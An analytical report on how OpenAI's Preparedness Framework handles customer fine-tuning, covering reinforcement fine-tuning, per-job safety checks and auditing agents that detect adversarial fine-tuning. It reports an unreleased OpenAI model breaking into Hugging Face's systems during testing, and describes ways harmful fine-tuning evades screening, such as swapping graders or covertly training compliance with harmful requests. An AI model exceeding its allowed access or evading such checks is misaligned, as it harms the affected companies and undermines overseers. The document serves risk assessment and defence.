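The new report could rely on restricted access. Version 2 lists fine-tuning access and rate limits among the conditions that OpenAI can vary between customers, so OpenAI could offer fine-tuning only to organisations whose identity and purpose it had checked. The report could also rely on monitoring. To test monitoring, OpenAI suggests having people and automated systems try to get past each layer, and measuring how much harmful use the layer catches and how often it raises a false alarm.

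OpenAI would have to take these measurements on fine-tuned versions. Some of its newer monitors are activation classifiers, which detect misuse from a model's internal activity. Fine-tuning can change that activity, so a classifier that works well on the base model may work less well on a customer's version. Monitors that read only the requests and answers don't have this weakness.

It would still be hard to decide whether the safeguards were good enough, because version 2 requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but gives no figure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, calls version 2 more sensibly structured than the beta but says its sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance. Two careful reviewers could agree that the clause applies to this second model but disagree about whether OpenAI may open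 it to fine-tuning.

OpenAI's recent leading models look more like the second example than the first. OpenAI treats some models as High in biology and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), has also treated models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026. Footnote 6 does not exempt a version of a model that has crossed a High threshold, whoever trains it.

### Steven Adler's two criticisms

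Adler first criticised OpenAI on this subject in March 2025, when the beta was still in force. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, he argued that companies underestimate the risks because they don't test versions specially trained to show how far a model can go in a dangerous task, such as designing a new biological weapon. He praised OpenAI as the only company that had promised to test such versions, but after reviewing its public reports he found it unclear whether OpenAI was keeping the promise. He wanted every leading company to do these tests, and proposed intermediate steps for those that were unwilling or unable.

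The GPT-4o system card largely supports Adler. It describes a version that OpenAI trained to stop refusing, but none that it trained to be better at biology or hacking. OpenAI may have done more than it published, which is why Adler claimed only that evidence was lacking.

A reader of Adler's post replied that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet on the day of release, because people go on to build better scaffolding and train the model for new tasks. That is true, so no amount of testing before release can establish how capable the model will become. But a company can still test the specialised versions it already has or can build. Another reader, who had worked on early tests for dangerous capabilities, recalled warning colleagues in 2022 that the effort would be "worse than useless" if it never included fine-tuning.

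Adler made his second criticism in April 2025, after OpenAI had published version 2. Goldman and Kahn reported that he accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. He was still happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework, and noted that it had not been strictly required to.

Adler's summary, as Goldman and Kahn reported it, was too broad. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI dropped its promise to test specially trained versions regardless of what access people would have. But it still promises to approximate everything an adversary could get out of a model, still expects to use fine-tuning when it will release the weights, and now lists enabling fine-tuning as a possible reason to reassess. If outsiders can only prompt a model, none of them can obtain a version trained for hacking, so testers might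 learn more by spending their time on the model people will actually use.

However, the reply does not account for theft. In the beta, OpenAI used the risk level without safeguards to decide how strongly to protect a model's weights. Specially trained versions were relevant to that decision because a thief could fine-tune stolen weights without restriction. Version 2 requires a set of security practices only for models that reach High. If OpenAI measures a hosted model without fine-tuning and finds it slightly below High, it may protect the weights less strictly, even though a thief could train the model past the threshold.

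Adler's word "quietly" also seems fair. In the change log at the end of version 2, OpenAI describes the new rules on elicitation as providing "more detail" and doesn't mention that it has dropped a promise. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), doesn't mention fine-tuning. Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on the change log because it was incomplete.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

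OpenAI is replacing version 2, for reasons that have little to do with customers' fine-tuning. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity capability in Astra, an unreleased model. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during OpenAI's testing of the model.

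On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the aim is to bring monitoring, alignment and security measures together across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023, but OpenAI wrote the current rules on fine-tuning in 2025.

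The August announcement is about models that OpenAI trains and runs itself. OpenAI reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release, a hold on the largest planned training run, and stricter isolation of the computers where models run code. It doesn't mention fine-tuning by customers or say whether it will keep the clause in section 3.2.

OpenAI appears not to have published a new version of the framework by early December 2026. It used version 2's definition when it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and reported that it was still working on a framework to codify such practices. Its November overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers protections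 from research to public release. The clause on enabling fine-tuning and footnote 6 therefore seem to remain OpenAI's public rules. In version 2, OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year, but it did not promise to change it or to publish the outcome of each review.

Under those rules, OpenAI could not simply reuse Astra's safety results if it decided to let customers fine-tune the model. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around its refusals to help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It measured both rates on models that no customer had fine-tuned. A new Safeguards Report would need the refusal rate for fine-tuned versions of Astra and evidence that the monitors still worked on them.

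## Reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini

In May 2025, three weeks after releasing o4-mini, OpenAI let customers train it by reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT). o4-mini is a small reasoning model, so it works through a long chain of thought before it answers. In RFT, the customer supplies a grader that scores the model's attempts, instead of example answers, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Because RFT differs so much from supervised fine-tuning, an estimate of what supervised fine-tuning could add to a model's dangerous abilities may not hold for RFT.

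### How a training job works

OpenAI's customer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, describes how a customer writes a grader, uploads one set of prompts for training and another for validation, and starts the job. OpenAI suggests beginning with several dozen to a few hundred prompts and accepts up to 50,000.

For each training prompt, the service samples several answers from the model and scores each with the grader. It then applies a policy-gradient update, a small change to the weights that makes higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. The service goes through the whole dataset this way, often more than once.

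In the guide's example, a customer trains o4-mini to answer questions about a fictional company's security policy. The model gives a verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and a short explanation. The verdict earns 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't, and a second model rates the explanation from 0 to 1. The grader weights them equally:

score = 0.5 × verdict + 0.5 × explanation

Suppose the question is whether the company encrypts data in transit. The policy mentions encryption only for stored data, so the right verdict is "needs review". The table shows four possible answers, with explanation scores from OpenAI's grading instructions.

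| Answer | Verdict | Explanation | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs review: the policy covers only stored data | 1 | 1.00 | 1.000 | +1.69 |
| Yes: the company encrypts data in transit and at rest | 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | −0.24 |
| Yes: encryption protects all data | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | −0.56 |
| No: the company doesn't encrypt data in transit | 0 | 0.00 | 0.000 | −0.88 |

The last column shows how strongly the update favours or discourages each answer. OpenAI doesn't give its formula in the guide, so these figures use a common one from open research, which Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*:

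advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Here the average is 0.344 and the standard deviation 0.389. The first answer becomes more likely and the other three less likely.

The service periodically tests the model on the validation prompts, which it doesn't use for training. At each test it saves a checkpoint (a complete copy of the model at that stage). It keeps the three checkpoints with the highest average validation scores, and the customer can use any of them. A rising validation score suggests that the model has learned something that applies beyond the training prompts. It can also mean that the model has learned to get high scores from the grader without answering correctly, so OpenAI tells customers to inspect the answers before relying on the model.

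### Why the model must sometimes succeed

OpenAI warns that if a model never succeeds at a task, "you cannot bootstrap to higher performance levels through RFT". This follows from the formula, because when every answer to a prompt scores 0, the average and every advantage are also 0, so the update does not favour any answer over another. The same happens when every answer is perfect.

How often a prompt produces something to learn from depends on the success rate p and the number of samples n. The chance of at least one success is

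1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 16 samples per prompt, a model with a 5% success rate has about a 56% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) of succeeding at least once. For a model with a 0.1% success rate, the chance is about 1.6% (1 − 0.999¹⁶). In one pass through 300 prompts, the first model would succeed at least once on about 168 of them and the second on about 5.

Sixteen samples is only an illustration, since OpenAI doesn't give the number. More sampling lowers the practical limit, but the model with the 0.1% success rate would need about 820 attempts per prompt to reach the same 56%. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to its version of the service, lists a setting that multiplies the computation used to explore answers.

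### Reading a low score on a dangerous-capability test

A success rate of 5% leaves 95 points to gain, and more than half of the prompts provide a training signal. At 90% only 10 points remain, and at 0.1% there is much more to gain but very little signal. Low but non-zero scores on a dangerous-capability test may therefore mark the abilities that RFT could improve most. U, the largest gain from permitted training, could be unusually large at a score of 5%, so a wide gap between that score and the threshold is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

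This inference holds only if the customer can write a grader that recognises success without a person's help, which is easy for many software tasks and much harder for laboratory work. The successes must also come from skill. A score of 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options may come from guessing alone, in which case training has little of value to reinforce.

An average score also doesn't show how the successes are distributed. A model that scores 5% might get every question right one time in twenty, or it might always answer the same 5% of questions correctly and always fail the rest. RFT has a lot to learn from in the first case and almost nothing in the second. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) found a pattern close to the second in models that had already had supervised fine-tuning. Most of the models'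 remaining errors were the same in every sample, which probably left reinforcement learning with less to learn from. Assessors could check for this by recording, and ideally publishing, success rates for each question over many attempts.

A score of zero also doesn't always rule out a gain. The limit applies to the grader's scores, and OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* recommends scores that rise smoothly as answers improve, rather than a simple pass or fail. A model might fail every attempt at a long task but get further on some than on others, and a grader that gives partial credit would detect the difference.

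Finally, the customer starts from the released model, which may succeed at a dangerous task far less often than the reduced-refusal variant because it refuses. Those refusals would make the task harder to learn, but only until training weakened them.

### The rare-disease demonstration

OpenAI first demonstrated the method on o1-mini, an earlier small reasoning model, in a December 2024 video called *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. The model received lists of symptoms a patient did and did not have, and had to rank the genes that might be responsible. Justin Reese, a computational biologist at Berkeley Lab, had worked with colleagues in Germany and at the Monarch Initiative to assemble the cases from hundreds of scientific publications.

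OpenAI trained the model on about 1,100 cases. The grader gave full marks if the correct gene came first, about 0.7 if it came second, and less if it came lower on the list. The training and validation cases had no correct genes in common, so the model could not do well in validation just by memorising which symptoms went with which gene.

On about 200 cases, o1-mini ranked the correct gene first 17% of the time before fine-tuning and 31% after. The larger o1 did so 25% of the time. The fine-tuned model included the correct gene somewhere in its list in up to 45% of cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to build specialized AI models for complex domains*.

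OpenAI staff ran the training and presented the results. The 14-point gain amounts to about 28 cases and is unlikely to be due to chance. The lead over o1 is only about 12 cases, so it is less certain. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a fine-tuned small model is weaker than a larger one the developer has already tested.

*Recreating OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning demo with Llama models* (2025) describes an independent attempt at a related task. Training an open model with 8 billion weights on about 600 examples cost about $50 and raised its accuracy from 24% to 50%, about the same as a version nearly nine times its size. But telling the untrained model to keep its reasoning short was enough to raise its accuracy to 38%. In 36% of cases, it had been running out of its text allowance before it named any genes. Better prompting could therefore have produced more than half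 of the apparent gain from training, and a careful capability assessment would already have included that part in the base model's score.

### What customers and outsiders measured

When OpenAI opened RFT for o4-mini, it published results from early customers. VentureBeat reported these figures:

| Customer | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Accordance AI | Tax analysis | 39% improvement in accuracy |
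| Ambience Healthcare | Assigning medical codes | 12 points above physicians |
| Harvey | Finding citations in legal documents | 20% improvement in F1, a combined measure of missed and false results |
| Runloop | Writing code for Stripe's payment service | 12% improvement |
| Milo | Complicated scheduling | 25 points more correct |
| SafetyKit | Content moderation | F1 rose from 86% to 90% |

VentureBeat doesn't identify who ran the tests. As with GPT-4o, OpenAI chose which results to advertise, and the customers were selling products built on the tuned models. The figures are also hard to compare. A "39% improvement" from a starting accuracy of 50%, for example, could mean a rise to 69.5% or to 89%. Ambience's figure compares its model with physicians, so it doesn't measure how much the training added. Only SafetyKit's result has scores from before and after, a gain of four points.

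Jesson tested the service for TensorZero, a company that makes tools for AI developers, and reported mixed results in *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?* RFT improved o4-mini at extracting names from text after only ten training examples. It also improved the model at programming tasks in a terminal after two training conversations, in a job that cost $168.57, but made it worse at customer service.

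The programming result is the most interesting for a risk assessment. The tasks required long sequences of commands, but the model was trained on 17 separate responses from the two conversations. If the result holds on larger samples, training on single responses can improve a model's performance over a whole sequence.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

These gains could mean that a model has learned to do something new, or that it now does reliably what it previously managed only sometimes. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish between these possibilities in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave open models many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning. The problems covered mathematics, programming and questions about images.

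The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the untrained models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an untrained model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses explain little of this, because the researchers checked the untrained model's answers to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in another set and found valid reasoning for 24. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made it easier to find solutions the model could already reach, but had narrowed the range of problems it could solve at all.

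If that is generally true, assessors could use the base model's score with many attempts as a rough ceiling on what a tuned version could do with one, without training anything.

A ceiling of this kind is not necessarily reassuring, because reliability can matter as much as new ability. Someone who can check answers easily, for instance by running a program, can already ask the base model the same question hundreds of times. But a novice in a laboratory can't tell which of 256 sets of instructions is right, so a model that is usually right the first time would help them far more.

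Improving reliability on each step also has a larger effect on long tasks. If a task has ten independent steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time, it completes the whole task about 0.6% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes the related argument that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving sub-tasks the model can already solve and combining them into longer chains of reasoning. On this view, the two explanations are closer than they seem, and a test that gives a model many attempts at short tasks could miss a large gain on long ones.

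Cai and colleagues exceeded this limit by combining reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. In five open models, ordinary reinforcement learning changed the share of mathematics problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of −0.5 percentage points, consistent with Yue and colleagues' result. When the researchers instead trained in three rounds, each beginning with a small set of worked solutions to problems near or beyond what the model could solve, the share rose by 9.8 points over the base models. The 0% limit therefore applies to reinforcement learning on its own, and a provider that lets customers combine it with supervised fine-tuning on the same model has to allow for a larger U.

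Worked examples can also be far more effective than reinforcement learning. Sagtani and Garg built a benchmark of 1,877 invented faults in AI training systems and automatically graded models' diagnoses. Fifteen steps of reinforcement learning barely changed the base model's score, from 0.311 to 0.314, while training on 1,200 worked examples raised it to 0.785 on the harder part of the benchmark. The base model started well above zero, so some initial success doesn't guarantee a gain. Fifteen steps is a short run, but a real job shown as an example in OpenAI's guide has only 20.

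These experiments don't settle what RFT can do to o4-mini, because the models that Yue, Cai and their colleagues trained had at most 32 billion weights, and OpenAI had already put o4-mini through large-scale reinforcement learning before customers could fine-tune it. The many-attempt score is a sensible first estimate of what RFT could achieve on short tasks, but a developer would still need to train some versions itself to find out how far off the estimate is.

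### What OpenAI tested before release

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) was the company's first under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI found that both models were below the High threshold after testing the versions it planned to launch and "helpful-only" versions, which refuse fewer requests. It acknowledged that additional fine-tuning could bring out more capability than these tests had.

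OpenAI wrote that several biology tests showed its models "on the cusp" of the High threshold. On a test of correcting laboratory procedures, o4-mini scored below the median expert's 42%. On multiple-choice questions about practical know-how, it beat the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63% but not the experts' consensus score of 80%.

The published cybersecurity results don't give an assessor enough information to predict the effect of RFT. With 12 attempts at each task, o4-mini solved 80% of hacking challenges at high-school level, 55% at college level and 41% at professional level. The 41% figure could mean that every professional task was equally hard for the model and it had about a 4% chance of success per attempt, in which case RFT might help a great deal. It could also mean that the model always solved 41% of the tasks and never solved the others, in which case RFT would probably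 add very little.

o4-mini also failed to break into either of two simulated networks unaided, or even with hints. In the simpler one, however, it sometimes reached every intermediate stage that OpenAI tracked and failed only at the last step. As a pass-or-fail result this is zero, but it is not the kind of zero that would reassure an assessor about training with partial credit.

Neither the system card nor the RFT guide reports dangerous-capability tests on a version of o4-mini trained by RFT, and the card doesn't mention fine-tuning by customers. OpenAI may have considered RFT under its framework's clause on enabling fine-tuning and privately decided that its existing results still held.

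There is a reasonable case for that decision in biology. o4-mini has much less factual knowledge than o3. It answered 20% of a set of short factual questions correctly, compared with 49% for o3. RFT isn't a good way to teach a model facts it never produces, and biological tasks are hard to grade automatically. The case is weaker in cybersecurity, where success is easier to check. In either field, OpenAI could have tested its judgment by running RFT on questions similar to its own evaluations, several of which it already graded automatically.

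The card also describes a protection outside the model's weights, a monitor that checks conversations for biological and chemical risks and can block answers. In a simulation on 309 conversations that red teamers had flagged as unsafe, it missed four. OpenAI doesn't report whether the monitor covers customer-tuned models or works equally well on them.

### Who could use the service

Before May 2025, OpenAI chose who could use RFT. It took applications for a research programme in December 2024 and later offered the method to a handful of startups in the OpenAI Pioneers Program. The May launch opened RFT to any "verified organization", but only for o4-mini.

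Verification requires someone to upload photos of an identity document and their face, according to *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. OpenAI accepted Greenblatt's documents immediately. The check makes anonymous misuse harder and gives OpenAI someone to hold responsible, but it does not establish what customers intend to do. It is much weaker than restricting access to organisations whose purpose OpenAI has reviewed.

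Other limits slowed large-scale training. Greenblatt could run four jobs a day by default, and training cost $100 per hour. He could not combine RFT with supervised fine-tuning, so he could not use the approach that worked for Cai and colleagues. But he could continue training a model that had already been through RFT, so gains could build up over several jobs.

At first, the service also trained only on single responses, so the model could not interact with its environment during training. In *Fine Tuning the Enterprise*, Zi, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, describes a later version called Agent RFT, which removed that limit by training a model while it uses tools. An estimate of U for the original service would not cover Agent RFT, whose training conditions are much closer to those of a real cyberattack.

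### Why the grader matters to data screening

A supervised fine-tuning file shows the provider which answers the customer wants, but an RFT file may contain no answers. Microsoft requires each example to end with the user's message, followed by any extra information the grader needs. That information can be a correct answer, as in the rare-disease cases, but some graders don't need one.

Greenblatt's own experiment is a harmless example. He gave o4-mini 300 topics and asked for a short joke about each. Another model scored the jokes for humour and relevance, and the grader deducted points for length. The file held only these requests. If he had kept the file and changed the grader to reward insults, he would have trained a very different model, and a screening system that checked only the file would not have detected the change.

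A provider therefore has to examine the grader together with the prompts to judge what a job will teach the model. Even then, the grader's effect can be hard to predict, because a few lines of code might reward a property that looks harmless, and instructions to a scoring model can be vague.

OpenAI was at least able to inspect the graders its customers used. Greenblatt found that graders had to be OpenAI's own models, simple text comparisons, or Python code running on OpenAI's machines without internet access, although VentureBeat had reported that customers could use outside models. Microsoft is previewing graders that run on the customer's own servers. With these, the provider would receive the scores but might not see the rule behind them.

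OpenAI says in its guide that training and test files go through automated screening, but it doesn't mention screening graders. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning*, a reference page for programmers, lists a command to "validate" a grader but doesn't describe it as a safety check. OpenAI may inspect graders without saying so, and Greenblatt noted that the service applies some moderation by default. The protection OpenAI does describe is a test of the finished model's behaviour in 13 categories, which applies whatever the grader rewarded.

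## The checks run on each fine-tuning job, and what they can show

Every fine-tuning job at OpenAI or Microsoft goes through automated checks before the customer can use the result. The checks look for content the companies forbid, such as hate speech or instructions for crimes. They don't measure whether training has made the model better at biology, hacking or AI research, so a fine-tuned model can pass them all and still be more dangerous than the model the developer assessed.

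### One job at OpenAI

Suppose a hospital trains o4-mini to assign billing codes to patients' notes. It uploads a training file and a test file. OpenAI's guide to reinforcement fine-tuning says that an automated process screens both files only once the hospital starts the job. Large files take longer to screen, but once a file has passed, the hospital can reuse it without delay.

If a file fails, the job ends with an error message. Customers have quoted this message on OpenAI's developer forum, for example in a thread called *Fine-tuning blocked*. According to the message, the file either contains too many examples that break OpenAI's usage policies or "attempts to create model outputs" that would break them. This wording suggests that OpenAI judges what the file would teach a model, as well as its individual examples.

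During training, the hospital can pause the job to try out the half-trained model, but OpenAI first runs its normal safety screening on that version. OpenAI keeps three checkpoints from a finished job, and the hospital can use any of them, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it also screens each one.

After training, OpenAI tests the model's behaviour in 13 categories of harmful content. It sets a pass mark for each category in advance. If too many examples fail in one category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the hospital which category it was, so that the hospital can change its data and train again. OpenAI applies the same categories and rule to supervised fine-tuning.

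One customer posted the log of a fine-tuning job in the forum thread *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*. Training took about 45 minutes. The service then created the tuned model and began evaluating it against OpenAI's usage policies. The name refusals_v3 suggests that the evaluation tests whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

OpenAI's guides give neither the pass marks nor the number of examples per category, which makes a pass hard to interpret. A model that gives a forbidden answer to 1% of harmful requests has about a 74% chance of giving none in 30 requests (0.99³⁰), but about a 5% chance of giving none in 300.

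If the model passes, the hospital can deploy it, and OpenAI monitors its use. Customers can assign each of their users an identifier. OpenAI warns in *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, that it may block identifiers linked to suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. It adds that an organisation that repeatedly breaks the rules can lose access altogether. These guides mention biology or chemistry as a risk only at the monitoring stage.

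OpenAI also tells customers to evaluate their own tuned models. This is sensible advice for a hospital that wants accurate billing codes, but it doesn't protect against a customer who wants a dangerous model.

### The same job at Microsoft

Microsoft checks both the data and the model when customers fine-tune OpenAI's models through its cloud service. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* covers GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Before training, Microsoft evaluates the hospital's data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds such content above a set severity level, the job fails and the hospital receives a message naming the types of harm.

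After training, Microsoft simulates a conversation with the tuned model and checks its answers for the same four types of harm. Microsoft's safety evaluators use language models as judges and calculate a "defect rate", which Microsoft defines as the percentage of undesired content they detect in the responses. If the rate is too high, the hospital can't deploy the model. The hospital doesn't have to pay for a job that fails either check.

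Customers can't change the thresholds, even if Microsoft has allowed them to adjust the content filters on their deployed models. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes the problem this caused for an organisation training a classifier. The data check found 70 instances of violence, but the organisation couldn't remove them because it needed them to train the classifier.

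Microsoft runs the evaluations in a private workspace for each customer and records only whether the model is deployable. This protects confidential data such as patients' notes, but Microsoft therefore keeps no scores from these checks that could show how much training typically changes a model. An assessor would need that information, among other things, to estimate U, the largest gain from permitted training.

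### Forbidden content and dangerous ability

Of OpenAI's 13 categories, two concern hate, two self-harm, two sexual content and two sensitive data. The other five are threatening harassment, violence, propaganda, advice that violates OpenAI's policies, and instructions for illicit acts. None corresponds to a tracked risk in the Preparedness Framework:

| Tracked risk | What a model at the High threshold can do | Nearest content category |
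|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Illicit acts |
| Cybersecurity | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Illicit acts, if the request is plainly criminal |
| AI self-improvement | Help OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer | None |

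The two lists also deal with very different amounts of harm. OpenAI's example of an illicit request is "how to shoplift". In the framework, OpenAI counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

A security company could train a model on thousands of expert code reviews until it finds software faults much more reliably. If the model still declines to write ransomware and produces no hateful or violent text, it should pass in all 13 categories, even though an attacker could use the same skill to break into systems. A publisher's model that writes explicit fiction might fail the test despite being no better at anything dangerous than the base model.

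Refusals count as successes in a test for forbidden content, whereas capability assessors avoid them by using a variant of the model that refuses less. A model that is highly skilled in biology and refuses reliably would therefore do well on the content test but worry a capability assessor.

OpenAI relied on evaluations of what Astra could do with the right tools and access when it concluded that the model had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Running such evaluations on every customer's model would be expensive, but cheaper tests exist. One is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which tests knowledge of biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, with a higher score meaning more dangerous knowledge. Microsoft ranks models by their WMDP scores on its public leaderboards but doesn't list the benchmark among its checks on fine-tuning jobs.

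A provider could run WMDP on the base model and on each tuned version. The difference in scores would roughly measure added knowledge, but it would be weak evidence of laboratory skill or the ability to carry out a long attack. It could also understate the change, because a model that a hospital has trained to answer only in billing codes may do badly on any other test. Still, a large rise would be a good reason to look more closely, and neither company's documented checks would detect it.

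### Errors that customers report

Customers' complaints show some of the ways the checks can go wrong, but not how often, because people mostly post on a forum when something has failed, and outsiders can't inspect the customers' files.

The most common complaint in these threads is that OpenAI rejects a file the customer considers clean. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer ran every example through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flags harmful text. The tool flagged hardly anything, but OpenAI still rejected the file. In the *Fine-tuning blocked* thread, a customer reports that OpenAI accepted a dataset for GPT-3.5 but blocked it for GPT-4.1 and all the GPT-4o models. Another customer, in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, had to cut a dataset from 120 lines to 15, and some of the lines removed mentioned politics. Cohen (2024),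 in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, describes a similar conflict between Microsoft's data check and OpenAI's moderation tool.

Some of these rejections may have been correct, since a file can teach forbidden behaviour without containing a forbidden sentence. OpenAI could also reasonably apply a stricter standard to more capable models. But it doesn't explain the standard to customers, so they delete lines until the file passes.

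Results also seem to change over time. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini failed the checks, although the same dataset and settings had previously produced a passing model. According to a reply, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence. If the check itself had changed, passes from different months would not mean the same thing. OpenAI doesn't say whether it retests older customer-tuned models when it changes its tests.

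Sometimes the evaluation crashes. The customer who posted the refusals_v3 log reports that the evaluation failed with an internal error three times in a row, in each of three jobs on two different base models. Other customers had reported the same fault in February 2026. The tuned model already existed by the time of the crash, and the customer asked whether it was usable. The safe design is to block the model until the evaluation has finished, but OpenAI's guides don't cover this case.

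### An automated auditor

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested a more thorough check in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*. Their auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, working as an agent. It could read the training file, query both the original and the fine-tuned model, run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, and write code. It investigated for as long as it chose, then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

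The researchers used OpenAI's service to create 13 tuned models. Eight came from different kinds of harmful job described in earlier research, chosen because ordinary content filters miss them. The other five came from benign jobs, such as training on a set of general instructions, questions about proteins and disease, or text in Kashmiri. The auditor carried out more than 1,400 audits with different combinations of tools. With each combination, it audited every model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of harmful jobs and 100 of benign ones.

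With all its tools, the auditor detected 56.2% of the harmful jobs at a false-positive rate of 1%. The next table compares this with the results for some more limited combinations of tools. Each column shows the share of harmful jobs the auditor caught with the alarm threshold set to keep the false-positive rate at the stated level.

| What the auditor could use | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
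| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training file only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training file, questions to both models, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Training file, questions to both models, benchmark adapted to the job | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The auditor did better when it could use what it read in the training file to decide how to test the model. OpenAI and Microsoft both inspect the file and then test the model, but neither says it uses findings from the file to choose the test questions. If they don't, they could improve their tests by doing so, without any new kind of access.

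The 56.2% detection rate depends on allowing one false alarm in the 100 benign audits, a false-positive rate of 1%. When Egler and colleagues allowed none, detection fell from about 90 of the 160 harmful audits to about 10. Even if the benign audits had been independent, one false alarm in 100 would be compatible with a true rate of around 5%. The uncertainty is larger because they were repeated audits of only five models. The researchers also set the score that triggers an alarm using the same audits on which they report the results. The result is good evidence that an auditor can catch many jobs that a simple filter misses, but the evidence about how many honest customers it would wrongly flag is weak.

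It is also unclear what should count as a false alarm. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes answered harmful requests, although not very helpfully. The auditor was right that training had weakened the model's refusals, even though nobody had intended this. The auditor had less reason to give high scores to the model trained on protein data, which it suspected of spreading false medical information.

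Claude Sonnet 4 is now an old model, and a newer one would probably understand harmful jobs better. But it might not raise fewer false alarms, because a stronger auditor is also better at finding ways to make a harmless model misbehave. In the experiment, extra tools raised the risk scores of harmful jobs and some benign ones.

A simple audit, using only the training file and questions to the two models, cost about $1 and took several minutes. The fine-tuning jobs cost $120 on average. An audit with all the tools costs more, but price is unlikely to stop a provider from auditing every job.

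### When harmful jobs are rare

An auditor's alarms are harder to act on if nearly all customers are honest. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are harmful, and uses an auditor with the rates from the study. It would catch

10 × 0.562 ≈ 6 harmful jobs

and would also flag

9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100 benign jobs

Only about one flag in 19 would be correct, and about four harmful jobs would pass. The number of harmful jobs is invented, and the result depends heavily on it:

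| Harmful jobs in 10,000 | Harmful jobs caught | Benign jobs flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 100 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 6 | 100 | 5% |
| 100 | 56 | 99 | 36% |

If the true false-positive rate were 5%, the provider would flag about 500 benign jobs to catch the same six harmful ones.

A provider that automatically blocked every flagged job would wrongly block many customers, and the forum complaints suggest this can happen. It would do better to have a person review the flagged jobs. Reviewing about 106 out of 10,000 is manageable, and the reviewer could start from the auditor's written report. A flag is useful for choosing which jobs to review because it raises the chance that a job is harmful from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 19.

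A pass is much weaker evidence, lowering the chance that a job is harmful from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,300. Most of the confidence that a passing job is harmless comes from the assumption that few customers mean harm, which the auditor did not establish.

### Detection results from 2026

Researchers have since tried other ways to detect harmful training. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a tuned model describe what it has learned. They created hundreds of versions of a model with known habits, such as playing down fire risks, then trained the add-on to make each version report its own habit. A provider could attach the same add-on to every customer's version of that base model.

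They tested it on nine models that had covertly learned to comply with harmful requests. A program used each model's reports to produce five guesses about what the model had learned, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right. The success rate averaged 57.8% over five runs per model, and the method succeeded at least once on seven of the nine models.

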